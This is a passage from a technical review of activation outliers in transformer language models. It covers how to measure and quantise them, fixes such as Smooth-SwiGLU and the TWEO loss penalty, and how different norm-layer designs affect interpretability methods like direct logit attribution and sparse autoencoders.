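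The largest activation also depends on settings that seem unrelated to outliers. In Sun and colleagues' pre-norm baseline, it was 3,818 when the model trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, 4,442 with 1,024 and 5,411 with 256. Splitting the same attention width into 64 heads instead of 32 lowered it from 3,818 to 2,523. These are single runs, but they suggest that changing the head width alone could reduce the largest activation by a third.

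### 2. Record peaks during training

Kurtosis can rise and fall during training, so the finished model may not show the worst moment. Liang and colleagues recorded both the peak and the final value of the largest activation in Swin-T, an image transformer with 28 million parameters:

| Version of Swin-T | Peak during training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,556 | 534 |
| Learned attention bias | 478 | 135 |
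| Extra term in the softmax | 811 | 143 |
| Attention gate | 976 | 126 |
| Outlier penalty in the loss | 22 | 15 |

Of the three architectural changes, the gate has the lowest final value but the highest peak. The final value is the relevant one for quantising a finished model, while the peak matters more for low-precision training.

Checkpoints can also miss activation peaks. *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs* (Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues, 2025) reports stable maximum activations early in training, but sporadic outliers within a 50-step window after 200 billion tokens. Storing the maximum over all steps is therefore safer than sampling one step in a thousand.

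### 3. Measure every site

| Site | What to read | Example of an outlier there |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | the stream before the next norm layer | the spike of 3,818 in a pre-norm model |
| Branch outputs | the raw output, before any output norm | the early feed-forward branch that adds the spike in Llama 2 7B |
| Norm gains | the largest and smallest gains against the median | QK-norm gains of the OP block in FP8 |
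| Queries and keys | both vectors after QK-norm, gains and RoPE | large channels in cached keys |
| Values | the vectors that attention averages | later layers of the OP block in FP8 |
| Feed-forward hidden activations | the input to the second feed-forward matrix | Llama 2 7B after 200 billion tokens |
| Embeddings and unembedding input | the embedding table and the last hidden state | the unembedding input of the OP block |
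| Learned scales | branch scales, step sizes and sink logits | the entry of 7.19 in PreAffine |
| Gradients | the gradient on each token at the attention input | the first token, often at 10 to 100 times its neighbours |

Checking an activation site requires measuring kurtosis, the max-median ratio of each token and the largest magnitude, because any one of them can miss an outlier that another detects. Gains and scales have no token dimension, so comparing their extreme values with the median is enough.

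The sample must include the first token and delimiters such as full stops and line breaks, because massive activations usually occur there. Some evaluation code discards the first token. In the earlier example with one entry of 3,818 among entries of 1, dropping that token would lower kurtosis from 886 to 1 without any change to the model. Reporting results separately for the first token, the delimiters and all other tokens avoids this problem and shows which kind of outlier is present.

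These measures are all based on single channels, so they can't detect a large component spread over many channels. You can find one by computing the share of the stream's total squared length that lies along its strongest direction. A high share combined with low kurtosis suggests that the model may still use one dominant component to rescale the others.

### 4. Quantise one site at a time

Converting one site to 8 bits while keeping the rest at 16 shows how much damage that site causes alone. Converting everything except that site shows whether it is responsible for a failure of the whole model. It is best to start with one scale per tensor, the setting most sensitive to outliers, and then repeat the test with one scale per token.

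Liang and colleagues did a coarse version of this on GPT-2-style models. Their 1.5-billion-parameter baseline had a perplexity of 13.84 in 16 bits. Quantising only the weights raised it to 14.27. Quantising only the activations raised it to 1,799 with one scale per tensor and 22.4 with one scale per token. The activations were clearly the problem, and a few extreme tokens were probably the main cause, because giving each token its own scale removed most of the damage.

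In the 0.8-billion-parameter baseline, by contrast, quantising only the weights raised perplexity from 14.92 to 2,228. The weights may contain outliers, or the model's huge activations may amplify small rounding errors in the weights. A test that quantised weights and activations together could not have distinguished the damage caused by rounding the weights from that caused by rounding the activations.

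### 5. Clamp or remove the largest channels

The last step tests whether the model still depends on its largest activations. Setting them first to zero and then to their average, as in the Llama 2 7B experiment, shows whether the model needs their exact values or only a constant.

Removing the same number of randomly chosen channels provides a control. If a design has removed its outliers rather than moved them, losing its largest channels should do little more harm than losing random ones. The test should also clamp the chosen channels at every layer, because later branches can rebuild a value removed at only one layer. The same test applies to any dominant direction found in step 3.

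A model that tolerates this step may still contain outliers, as three of the Gemma models do. Those outliers would be unimportant to the model's predictions but could still make an integer grid coarser.

### Hidden activations of gated feed-forward layers

The changes to norm layers in the previous sections mostly act on the residual stream, on branch inputs and outputs, or on queries and keys. Apart from the modified nGPT trained in 4 bits, none of these designs normalises the vector inside the feed-forward branch, between its first and last matrices. In a SwiGLU layer, entry $i$ of this vector is

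$$a_i=\text{SiLU}(g_i\cdot\tilde h)\,(u_i\cdot\tilde h)$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalised input, and $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the $i$-th rows of the gate and up matrices. As in the earlier account of spikes, SiLU hardly changes large positive inputs, which leaves a product of two projections that can be rewritten as

$$(g\cdot\tilde h)(u\cdot\tilde h)=\tfrac14\Big[\big((g+u)\cdot\tilde h\big)^2-\big((g-u)\cdot\tilde h\big)^2\Big]$$

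If both rows have length $r$ and the cosine between them is $\rho$, and $\tilde h$ has length $\sqrt d$, the largest possible magnitude is

$$|a|_{\max}\approx r^2d\,\frac{1+|\rho|}{2}$$

At width 4,096 with rows of length 1, this gives a ceiling of 2,048 for perpendicular rows and 4,096 for rows pointing in the same or opposite directions. An ungated GeLU layer can reach only 64, because it has one projection instead of a product of two. Aligning the rows therefore at most doubles the ceiling, while doubling the length of both rows quadruples it. Alignment also makes the ceiling easier to reach, because a token that points along $g$ reaches it if $u$ is aligned with $g$, but produces zero if $u$ is perpendicular to $g$.

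An output norm acts only after the last matrix, so it can hide a huge hidden value but not prevent it.

The converse also happens, with a spike in the branch output but perhaps none in the hidden vector. Liang and colleagues found an activation of 880 in an image transformer with an ordinary GeLU layer. Ignoring the GeLU, they broke the first matrix into its singular directions $u_i$ and $v_i$ (unrelated to the rows above) with singular values $s_i$, so that output channel $k$ is

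$$y_k=\sum_i s_i\,(w\cdot u_i)(v_i\cdot x)$$

where $w$ is row $k$ of the last matrix. The strongest direction alone gave $18.189\times9.1847\times5.6165\approx938$, and 884 after they included the GeLU. The hidden vector had a component of about 102 along that direction. If that component was spread evenly over the layer's hidden channels (3,072 in the usual version of this model), each entry would be only about 1.8. Neither site can therefore stand in for the other.

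### What FP8 training showed

Fishman and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B in FP8 beyond the roughly 100 billion tokens where earlier FP8 experiments had stopped, and the loss diverged after about 200 billion. They traced the failure to the SwiGLU output, the hidden vector $a$. In one outlier channel, the correlation between the gate row and the up row started low and rose sharply between 125 and 210 billion tokens, while the norms of both rows grew.

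They also offer a proof that the rows must align. It considers a point where training with weight decay has settled and assumes that the sigmoid inside SiLU is nearly flat for all inputs. The gradient equations then reduce to

$$u=Ag,\qquad g=Au$$

with the same symmetric matrix $A$, from which Fishman and colleagues conclude that $u=g$ or $u=-g$. This doesn't quite follow. If $A$ is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1, then $u=(1,1)$ and $g=(1,-1)$ satisfy both equations, although they are perpendicular. The proof needs a further condition to exclude such cases, so the measured alignment is better evidence than the theorem.

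In their best test, which follows the logic of step 4, they left only the SwiGLU output in 16 bits and kept the other quantised tensors in FP8. The model trained without diverging, so they concluded that RMSNorm and attention were not responsible. The test does not fully support the conclusion about attention, because the attention dot products were already in 16 bits. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that a Llama model with the SwiGLU problem fixed still diverged when those dot products were also in FP8.

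The fix, Smooth-SwiGLU, multiplies each hidden channel by a factor $s_i$ before rounding and divides by it afterwards. In exact arithmetic the layer computes the same function, so the outlier is still part of the model. For inference the factors can go into the weights:

$$u_i\leftarrow s_i\,u_i,\qquad w_{\text{down},i}\leftarrow\frac{w_{\text{down},i}}{s_i}$$

where $w_{\text{down},i}$ is the column of the last matrix that reads channel $i$. If one channel peaks at 100 times the level of the others, its column grows 100-fold relative to theirs. This is a moved outlier in the plainest sense. FP8 tolerates it, and the 7-billion-parameter model matched its 16-bit baseline, but an integer format with one scale for the whole matrix might not.

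Later work complicates the explanation based on alignment. FOG-max trained stably with low kurtosis even though its activation function, xIELU, is quadratic. Hernández-Cano and colleagues therefore argue that quadratic growth can't be the whole explanation. FOG also changes the norm layers, so we can't tell from this comparison what else is needed.

Smoothing this site isn't enough for 4-bit training either. *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 training* (2025) combined Smooth-SwiGLU with per-tensor scaling and stochastic rounding in Llama models, and the gap to 16-bit training still grew with model size.

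### Penalising large activations in the loss

TWEO, Liang and colleagues' method, leaves the architecture alone and adds a penalty on the output $A^{(\ell)}$ of every transformer block:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{TWEO}}=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\text{mean}\left[\left(\frac{|A^{(\ell)}|}{\tau}\right)^4\right]$$

The mean runs over all texts, tokens and channels, and $\tau$ is 3. The training loss includes this term with a weight of 0.01. Because of the fourth power, an activation of 30 adds 10,000 times as much to the term as one of 3.

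In the GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the penalty lowered the peak activation from 32,889 to 19. FP8 training failed without the penalty, with a perplexity of 93.28, but reached 12.58 with it. This is close to the 16-bit model's perplexity, which was 12.39 with the penalty and 13.84 without it. A penalty would not normally improve perplexity this much, and two of the other 16-bit baselines seem to have collapsed during training, so weak baselines may explain part of the gain.

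Liang and colleagues argue that extreme outliers don't depend on the data. A trained Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters still produced activations above 1,000 when they fed it random noise, while an untrained copy stayed below 10 on real text. This shows that trained weights can produce outliers without real text as input, but the training data may still have shaped those weights. The test also doesn't rule out an effect of position, because a sequence of noise still has a first position.

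The penalty covers block outputs but not the feed-forward branch's hidden activations. Successful FP8 training suggests that these activations were manageable, but the language models were GPT-2-style, and the standard GPT-2 has no gated layers. Whether the penalty also controls the hidden activations in a SwiGLU layer remains to be tested.

### Two results that look like success

A model can have high kurtosis even when its largest activation is small, as Qwen3-Next does. Suppose one channel of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model, whose width is 1,600, equals 18 on every token while the others have magnitude 1. The largest activation is within the range reported for TWEO, but kurtosis is about 46. Even if the channel stayed at 18 in every block, TWEO's penalty would add only $0.01\times6^4/1{,}600\approx0.008$ to the loss. A spike of 3,000 on one token in 1,024, also present in every block,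 would add about 6,100. TWEO therefore protects much better against massive activations than against outlier features.

Good accuracy after quantisation can also be misleading, because the method may have avoided the outliers. Liang and colleagues applied SmoothQuant to the same GPT-2 model in 8 bits:

| Model and method | Residual stream | Perplexity, one scale per tensor | Perplexity, one scale per token |
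|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, SmoothQuant | 16-bit | 14.81 | 14.01 |
| Baseline, SmoothQuant | 8-bit | 1,876.70 | 21.93 |
| With TWEO, plain absmax | 8-bit | 13.06 | 12.63 |

The baseline scored well in the first row only because the residual stream, where its outliers were, stayed in 16 bits, so that score doesn't show that the baseline was free of outliers. A report of good quantised accuracy should therefore list which tensors the method rounded and how many scales it used. Even then, accuracy isn't a direct test, because the 4-bit results in *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* came from better accumulation in the dot products, not from smaller rounding errors.

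### The designs against the sites

In the table below, "absent" means that measurements found no outlier by the usual criteria, and "reduced" means a smaller one than in a comparable baseline. The table includes attention sinks because an outlier's function can move there even when no large activation does. The entries for the OP block's queries, keys, values and gains come from FP8 training. Its two entries for the residual stream use the kurtosis formula of He and colleagues, which responds to both kinds of outlier. The last entry for the design with Muon follows from the fact that its norm layers have only one gain each.

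Only pre-norm and FOG have an entry for feed-forward hidden activations. For every other design, it is unknown whether outliers have moved there.

| Design | Spikes in the residual stream | Outlier features in the residual stream | Attention sinks | Queries, keys and values | Feed-forward hidden activations | Gains and learned scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | present | present | present | present | present | present |
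| Post-norm | not measured | present | not measured | not measured | not measured | present |
| Sandwich norm, 7-billion-parameter test model | reduced | not measured | present | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| Sandwich norm, Gemma 2 and 3 | present | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| Output norm with QK-norm | absent | not measured | present | not measured | not measured | not measured |
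| Pre-norm with QK-norm | present | present | present | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| OP block | reduced | reduced | not measured | present | not measured | present |
| DynamicTanh | reduced | not measured | present | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| FOG | not measured | reduced | not measured | present | reduced | not measured |
| nGPT | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured |
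| Attention gate | reduced | present | reduced | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| Attention gate with PreAffine | reduced | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured | present |
| Attention gate with GatedNorm | reduced | reduced | not measured | not measured | not measured | reduced |
| Sink logit | absent | present | absent | not measured | not measured | present |
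| Muon, single-gain norm and embedding projection | absent | absent | not measured | not measured | not measured | absent |
| TWEO penalty | absent | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured |

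## What each design changes for interpretability

Interpretability researchers explain a model's output by splitting its internal vectors into parts, such as the contributions of separate branches. Outliers distort measurements of these parts, but removing outliers often means changing the equations that make the split possible, so the design with the smallest outliers is not always the easiest to analyse.

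The entries below follow from the block equations, with gains of 1 and position encoding left out. They are derivations, not measurements.

| Design | Weight of a branch output in the final stream | How a branch reads the stream | What determines an attention logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 1 | divided by its size | one matrix |
| Sandwich norm | 1, after rescaling | divided by its size | one matrix |
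| Output norm with QK-norm | 1, after rescaling | linearly, for values and feed-forward inputs | one matrix and the query and key lengths |
| OP block | fixed | linearly, for values and feed-forward inputs | the same with QK-norm, one matrix with a tanh cap |
| Post-norm | varies by token | linearly | one matrix |
| nGPT | varies by token | linearly | one matrix and the query and key lengths |

### Pre-norm gives an exact sum

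Applying the pre-norm update repeatedly gives the expression that Sun and colleagues use to explain why spikes persist:

$$h_L=h_0+\sum_{\ell<L}F_\ell\big(\text{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Direct logit attribution calculates how much a branch contributed to a predicted token's logit by dividing the branch's output by the root mean square of the final residual stream, then taking the dot product with that token's row of the unembedding. The contributions add up exactly to the logit, but they don't predict the effect of removing a branch, because removal also changes the root mean square.

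The branch that cancels a spike is an extreme case. Suppose a token's activation is 3,818 in one channel and 1 in each of the other 4,095, and the last branch adds −3,817 to the spike channel and nothing elsewhere. Direct logit attribution assigns this branch no contribution through the other channels, but without the branch, the final norm layer would shrink each of them from 1 to 0.017.

Measurements confirm that a few channels can dominate comparisons between tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the average cosine between random tokens into contributions from each channel. Three channels supplied 97% of it in the last layer of GPT-2, and a single one supplied over 99% in two layers of XLNet, another early language model. In layer 11 of BERT, a post-norm model, cosines computed without one channel explained less than 5% of the variation in the original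 cosines. Yet removing certain other channels changed the models' predictions more. Standardising each channel (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) largely stopped a few channels from dominating the cosines.

### How spikes inflate sparse-autoencoder scores

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each direction, or feature, corresponds to something meaningful. They often judge an SAE by the share of the activations' variance it reproduces.

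A spike can account for most of that variance. Let $w$ be the share along the strongest direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that if the SAE reproduces this direction almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the other variance}\approx\frac{\text{unexplained share of all variance}}{1-w}$$

The next table applies the formula to the largest activations in Sun and colleagues' models, assuming texts of 128 tokens, one spike on the first token, and a variance of 1 in every other channel at width 4,096. The values are illustrative because nobody has reported SAE results for these models.

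| Design | Largest activation | Variance along the spike | Error understated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 3,818 | 96.5% | 29 |
| Sandwich norm | 520 | 34% | 1.5 |
| Output norm with QK-norm | 92 | 1.6% | 1.02 |

With texts of 4,096 tokens, the pre-norm share would fall to 46%, because the first token would be a smaller part of the sample.

Delisle and Tan measured how much of the variance lies in the strongest direction in the middle layers of ten models, using texts of at most 128 tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, that direction held 97% of the variance, but only 3% when they left out the first token. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it still held 99.7% without the first token, so leaving that token out does not work for every model. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the strongest direction unexplained. The total-variance figure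 therefore understated the unexplained share by a factor of about 890.

Spikes also affect which features look important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero, then looked for matching features in SAEs trained from other random seeds. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. An SAE can represent the dominant direction using many different sets of partly aligned features whose other components cancel, and the set differs between seeds. Removing one feature breaks the cancellation. In four models, deleting only the feature's component outside the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the increase in loss.

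The two Gemma 2 models, which use sandwich norm, were the least affected. Their top-50 features had matches 87% and 92% of the time. Smaller spikes would be expected to have this effect, but Delisle and Tan don't attribute it to the norm layers, and Gemma 2 differs from the other models in many ways. The strongest direction still held 78% and 70% of the variance, enough to understate the remaining error by factors of about 4.6 and 3.3.

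An analyst can also correct the problem without changing the language model. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. In every model where important features had been less reproducible than average, the share of top-50 features with a match rose, from a range of 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. But over the whole dictionary the share stayed between 44% and 68%, so spikes explain only part of why SAEs differ between seeds.

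### Output norms tie the heads together

Sandwich norm and output norm keep the exact sum over branches but complicate the split within a branch. If $o_1,\dots,o_H$ are the vectors that the attention heads would add to the stream, head $a$ contributes

$$\frac{o_a}{\text{rms}\big(\sum_b o_b\big)}$$

so its contribution depends on every other head. Suppose 32 heads write unrelated vectors with a root mean square of 1. Each contributes a vector of size $1/\sqrt{32}\approx0.18$. If one head's output becomes ten times as large, the contribution of each of the others falls to $1/\sqrt{131}\approx0.09$, although their own outputs haven't changed. Removing a head likewise rescales all the rest. The same applies to the hidden channels of a feed-forward branch.

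One can record the denominator for a given text and treat it as a constant. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026) notes that some interpretability methods already do this with norm layers. This method describes exactly what happened on that text, but not what would happen after an intervention, which can change the denominator. The size of the resulting error in sandwich-norm models remains to be measured.

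### QK-norm breaks the single-matrix account of attention

In ordinary attention, the logit between two tokens is bilinear in the vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ that the head reads, which means that it is linear in each when the other stays fixed. The product $M=W_Q^\top W_K$ therefore determines every logit, and analysts can study that one matrix. With QK-norm and gains of 1, the logit becomes

$$z_{i,j}=\sqrt{d_h}\;\frac{x_i^\top M x_j}{\|W_Qx_i\|\,\|W_Kx_j\|}$$

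The numerator still depends only on $M$, but the denominator depends on the two matrices separately. Consider two heads of width 2. In head A, both matrices are the identity. In head B, $W_Q$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and $W_K$ has ¼ and 1. Both have the same $M$, the identity. A token $(1,1)$ attends to tokens $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$:

| Head | Dot products without QK-norm | Cosines with QK-norm |
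|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| B | 1 and 1 | 0.97 and 0.24 |

Without QK-norm the heads are identical. With it, head B strongly prefers the first token, and $M$ gives no hint of this.

Methods that work directly with the queries and keys avoid the problem. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) compare the covariance of query-key pairs that share a chosen feature with that of pairs that don't. The difference between the two matrices shows which directions encode the feature. In a small test model with known features, swapping two keys' coordinates along these directions moved all the attention from one token to the other. They also applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and to Qwen3-4B, whose family uses QK-norm. In principle the method works on QK-norm models if the analyst uses the queries and keys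 after normalisation, since their dot product still gives the logit. It finds only features the analyst has defined in advance, and it becomes less reliable when a head represents more features than its width allows.

QK-norm also removes key length as a possible sign that a model has learned a biased solution. In a toy task in *QUEST*, biased solutions learned by models with unnormalised keys did poorly on test data, and the answer tokens those solutions favoured had much longer keys.

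QK-norm may also make attention maps slightly less informative. Tao and colleagues inserted relevant sentences into distracting text and measured how clearly attention separated the two. In their 7-billion-parameter models, the signal-to-noise ratio for one relevant sentence was 0.272 without QK-norm and 0.238 with it. For three relevant sentences, the ratios were nearly equal, at 0.418 without QK-norm and 0.415 with it.

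### How nGPT rescales earlier contributions

In nGPT, the stream moves part of the way towards a branch output and then returns to length 1. If the branch output is orthogonal to the current stream and every channel has step size $\alpha$, one step multiplies everything already in the stream by

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2}}$$

At the starting step size of 0.05 this is about 0.9986. After the 48 steps of a 24-layer model, the first vector keeps a coefficient of $0.9986^{48}\approx0.936$. Trained models take larger steps. Using the average step sizes in *nGPT* for every channel and layer gives very different coefficients:

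| Layers | Step size, attention and feed-forward | First vector | First attention output | Last feed-forward output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.05 and 0.05 (start of training) | 0.936 | 0.049 | 0.053 |
| 24 | 0.25 and 0.37 (trained) | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.51 |
| 36 | 0.20 and 0.32 (trained) | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.43 |

These coefficients are derived by assuming that each branch output is orthogonal to the stream, which need not be true in a real model. An output that overlaps with the stream carries part of the old direction forward, so early information can survive better than the table suggests. Still, the table shows that a step size quantifies a branch's contribution to that step but not to the final prediction, which qualifies the claim in *nGPT* that step sizes directly quantify each branch's contribution. Post-norm has a similar problem, since it also divides all earlier contributions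 by a new number after every branch.

nGPT has advantages too. A branch reads the stream without an input norm, so a component's effect on a value vector before attention doesn't depend on what else the stream contains. Spikes on the first token also can't dominate an SAE's score as they do in pre-norm models. The squared distance between two unit vectors is at most 4, so in texts of 128 tokens the first token can add at most about 0.03 to the variance. The total is close to 1 if ordinary tokens point in varied directions.

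A brief literature search found no interpretability study of an nGPT language model that tests these predictions. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) constrains a small model's residual stream to unit length to study how it moves from memorising to generalising. The constraint sped up this transition on modular addition but not on a task involving permutations of five items. The architecture shares only the unit-length hidden state with nGPT, so the results are weak evidence about nGPT.

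### Models without norm layers

The OP block should be the easiest of these designs for attribution. Its final stream is a sum of branch outputs with fixed weights, and no norm layer follows it, so removing a term from that sum changes the logits by exactly the amount direct logit attribution gives. With a tanh cap instead of QK-norm, each attention logit is also a fixed increasing function of $x_i^\top Mx_j$, so $M$ again determines it. DynamicTanh doesn't share these benefits, because it scales every channel by a different amount that depends on the input.

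The closest experimental test removes norm layers after training. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm of GPT-2 with a constant, which makes the layer linear. Replacing all of them at once ruined the model, so they replaced one at a time and fine-tuned after each step. They also added a loss term that penalised differences between tokens' standard deviations before the unembedding.

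The procedure worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Validation loss was 0.014 to 0.067 higher than in control models that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. The largest model was less robust. On the Pile, a broader text collection, extreme errors on a few sequences raised its average loss to 130, although its median loss was close to the original model's.

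For interpretability, the results were mixed:

| Test | With LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Error of direct logit attribution for attention heads | 49% | 0% |
| Share of heads with a first-token sink | 55.3% | 45.3% |
| Average entropy of predictions, GPT-2 Medium | 2.86 | 2.53 |

The zero error follows from the algebra, so the informative figure is the 49%, which measures how inaccurate attribution was in the original GPT-2 Small. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping an activation between two texts, did not become more accurate. Baroni and colleagues conclude that other nonlinearities probably limit its accuracy. OP models would have those nonlinearities too.

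The first token's vector also lost its unusual length, which had reached about 3,600 in GPT-2 Medium, but most attention sinks remained. The extra loss term encouraged the drop in length, though Baroni and colleagues saw it without that term too.

The lower entropy means the model became more confident, and its calibration also worsened. Some neurons in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 write large vectors that affect all logits almost equally. With LayerNorm, such a vector increases the denominator, which shrinks the differences between logits and lowers confidence. Without LayerNorm, ablating the three strongest of these neurons no longer affected the loss. A model without norm layers may therefore be easier to analyse partly because it no longer regulates its confidence in this way. This limits its use as a stand-in for the original.

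### Gated attention

A gate changes what an attention map means. A head can give 90% of its attention to one token and still add almost nothing if its gate is nearly closed, so an analyst has to read the gate values along with the attention weights. With a per-channel gate $g_i$, the matrix that carries information from token $j$ to token $i$ becomes

$$W_O\,\text{diag}(g_i)\,W_V$$

which differs for every token $i$. A per-head gate multiplies the fixed matrix $W_OW_V$ by a single number, so it should be easier to analyse.

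Gates can also change what a sink does. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that broadcast shared information to many tokens. In its experiments, gating eliminated the detected sinks of the first kind but increased those resembling the second. Two sinks that look the same on an attention map may therefore need different explanations. According to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), it is still unclear how gates suppress sinks.

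A model without massive activations can still have distorted cosine similarities. Qiu and colleagues found that outlier features persist in GPT-OSS, which uses a learned sink logit instead of a gate. Its vectors therefore still need the channel-by-channel check that Timkey and van Schijndel used.

### Fewer outliers do not make channels meaningful

Low kurtosis shows that activations are spread evenly over the channels, but not that each channel represents a concept. The earlier example had a single spike and a kurtosis of 886. If its ordinary entries have random signs, a Hadamard rotation spreads the spike over all 4,096 channels and lowers kurtosis to about 1. The model's predictions stay the same if its weights are rotated to match. But each new channel mixes all the old ones, so any meaning the old channels had is harder to find.

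Removing a dominant direction doesn't reliably make the remaining SAE features more meaningful. When Delisle and Tan removed it, automatically generated descriptions of the most important features became more accurate for GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen-2.5-7B, but less accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The average accuracy of simple classifiers using the SAE features changed by less than one percentage point in every model. To show that a channel carries meaning, researchers need to test what activates it and what changes when they intervene on it.
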